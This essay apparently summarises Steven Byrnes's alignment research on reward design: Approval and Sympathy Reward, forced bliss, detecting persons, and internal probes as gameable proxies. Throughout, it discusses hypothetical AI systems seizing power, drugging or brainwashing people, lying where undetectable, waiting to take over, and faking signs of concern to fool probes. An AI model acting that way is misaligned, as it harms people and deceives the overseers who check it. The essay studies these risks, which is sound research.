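Approval Reward should counter this because it gives people desires about their own conduct. Someone who takes pride in respecting others doesn't drug them, even if it would make them happy. *Reward Function Design* explains why such a desire differs from a desire for an outcome. A system that wants humans to end up in control could seize power now and give it back later, but one that wants humans to remain in control can't, because it judges the whole plan and not only the final result.

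But the two drives could conflict. Byrnes suggests that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should work, since an extremely strong one leads to forced bliss and an extremely weak one does nothing. To illustrate when this holds with invented figures, suppose that a plan's value is the strength of sympathy times the pleasure the plan brings people, plus everything else the system cares about, such as pride and effort.

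| Plan | Pleasure for people | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Force bliss on everyone | 10 | −6 |
| Help people who want help | 2 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Helping beats doing nothing if the strength is above 0.25, and forced bliss beats helping if it is above about 0.69, so at any strength in between the system helps people without drugging them. Now suppose that the system invents a drug ten times as powerful, so that forced bliss brings 100 units of pleasure. Forced bliss then beats helping at any strength above about 0.06, so any strength high enough to make the system help people would make it drug them instead. To prevent this, its dislike of coercion would have to grow with its power, or rule out some plans whatever their benefits.

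Another worry is that the system might respect social norms but slowly change them until people accepted forced bliss. Byrnes answers that a system with real foresight, and pride in the kind of influence it has on the world, would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, but doesn't know the right balance.

### Who counts as a person

The system could also care about the wrong things. If its detectors for people were too narrow, it might be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, and if they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't, and reading an article can make someone start caring about bees.

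Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and speech, which engineers already know how to build. He leans towards making the system care specifically about people, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. However, farm animals suffer largely because treating them better would require sacrifice, so a system that followed people's wishes might let that suffering continue. But if the system cared about animals directly, it might put their interests ahead of what people want. Programmers would have to choose between these risks before they knew what the system would do with its power.

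### Whether kindness needs a chance of being caught

Byrnes wavered for a long time over whether kindness that comes from Approval Reward could survive a great imbalance of power. In his notes, he argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks that such kindness is largely a way of getting admiration. An AI system with that motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Byrnes considers himself unusually honest, but when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed, because being caught is at least conceivable. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would stop it from lying. People who have nobody to answer to, or no contact with others, often start to behave badly too.

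The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't respond, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody plans to brainwash a cartoon character. The optimist also considers Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. If he mainly wanted approval, he would do the opposite. He fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being.

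The point about Byrnes is good, but his pride may still depend on having spent his life among people who could catch him. The optimist's other example, Lee Kuan Yew, is weaker. Byrnes says that Lee had plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, but Lee's government held some opponents for years without trial. The optimist also suggests that if people need occasional contact with reality to stay kind, engineers might find the cause of that need and remove it. The pessimist doubts this, because if a system never checks its reactions against experience, their meaning may change.

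Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but don't arise automatically. Much depends on how a person comes to be proud of something. A man might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires love wine, or because he loves it himself and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI. If a system wants a particular person's approval, it succeeds whenever that person approves, whether or not it was honest, so it will probably learn to seem honest.

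He prefers the second route, and thinks his own honesty came from it. He hates being confused and loves understanding things, and this somehow grew into pride in telling the truth. He suggests that compassion can develop similarly. People learn that it is good to be around others who show them compassion, come to admire compassion, and then take pride in their own. But an AI system that never needed anyone's compassion might not begin this process.

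A commenter proposed making AI systems averse to risk instead, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. This wouldn't require them to be kind. Byrnes replied that the same preference could lead a system to collect its payment for advice that only sounds good. He argues elsewhere in the notes that a ruthless system afraid of being caught would wait for a better plan.

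His favourite plan is to build a truth-loving system that tells people what it has worked out about the dangers of AI. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others seem worse. In a comment under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work for advanced AI, though he has no proof that it can't.

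### Inner signals are proxies too

The main objection to all these proposals, which Byrnes has partly accepted, is that a learner could fake even an internal sign of concern. He said he hoped to work out whether any non-behaviourist rewards avoid this problem.

Curiosity rewards, which a program earns by being surprised, show that an inner signal can mislead even when it is measured correctly. In 2018, researchers put a virtual television in a maze and let such a program change the channel, which brought up a random picture each time. The program could never predict the next picture, so it kept earning rewards for surprise even though there was nothing to learn from the television. As a result, it took much longer to learn its way through the maze.

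A faked signal need not replace the real thing completely. Suppose that a probe's reading is

reading = 0.8 × concern + 0.6 × gentle tone

because the examples of concern that researchers used to train it were also mostly gentle. If training raises the reading directly, and both ingredients are equally easy to change, each grows in proportion to its weight. Concern then accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the increase and tone for 0.6² = 0.36, so most of the improvement is real. If tone is four times as easy to change, it contributes 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, and concern's share falls to 0.64 / 2.08, or about 31 per cent.

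This fits the point in Nanda's essay that training tends to take the easiest route. A detector can therefore be useful even if it can be fooled, as long as fooling it is harder than learning what developers want. He also points out that every training signal is a proxy, including a person's judgement of an answer, and sees no reason in principle why proxies inside the model should be worse.

The Goodfire experiment is a modest success by this standard. After training, the probes worked about equally well for choosing corrections whether they were run on the trained model or the frozen copy, so the model seems to have learned to correct errors rather than to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change this. Their model also had little opportunity to deliberately deceive anyone, unlike the systems Byrnes worries about.

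Byrnes describes another dilemma for any detector of good motives. If programmers keep updating it with new examples, the system will eventually reach situations where their labels are wrong, and it will learn the wrong lesson. If they stop updating it, the system's ideas will keep changing until the detector no longer picks out the same motives. He finds both outcomes unacceptable, but if he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do.

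Byrnes has also changed his mind about the Omega story, in which he refuses to destroy a planet of happy aliens for a bubble tea. He used to associate such refusals with under-sculpting, where desires stop adjusting to reward. He now thinks that under-sculpting alone produces things like phobias, and that what matters is that the reward depends on the right thing, in this case his belief that the aliens are happy. But a system that gets its reward from believing that people are well has a reason to avoid finding out that they aren't, unless something else, such as Byrnes's love of understanding, makes it want to know.
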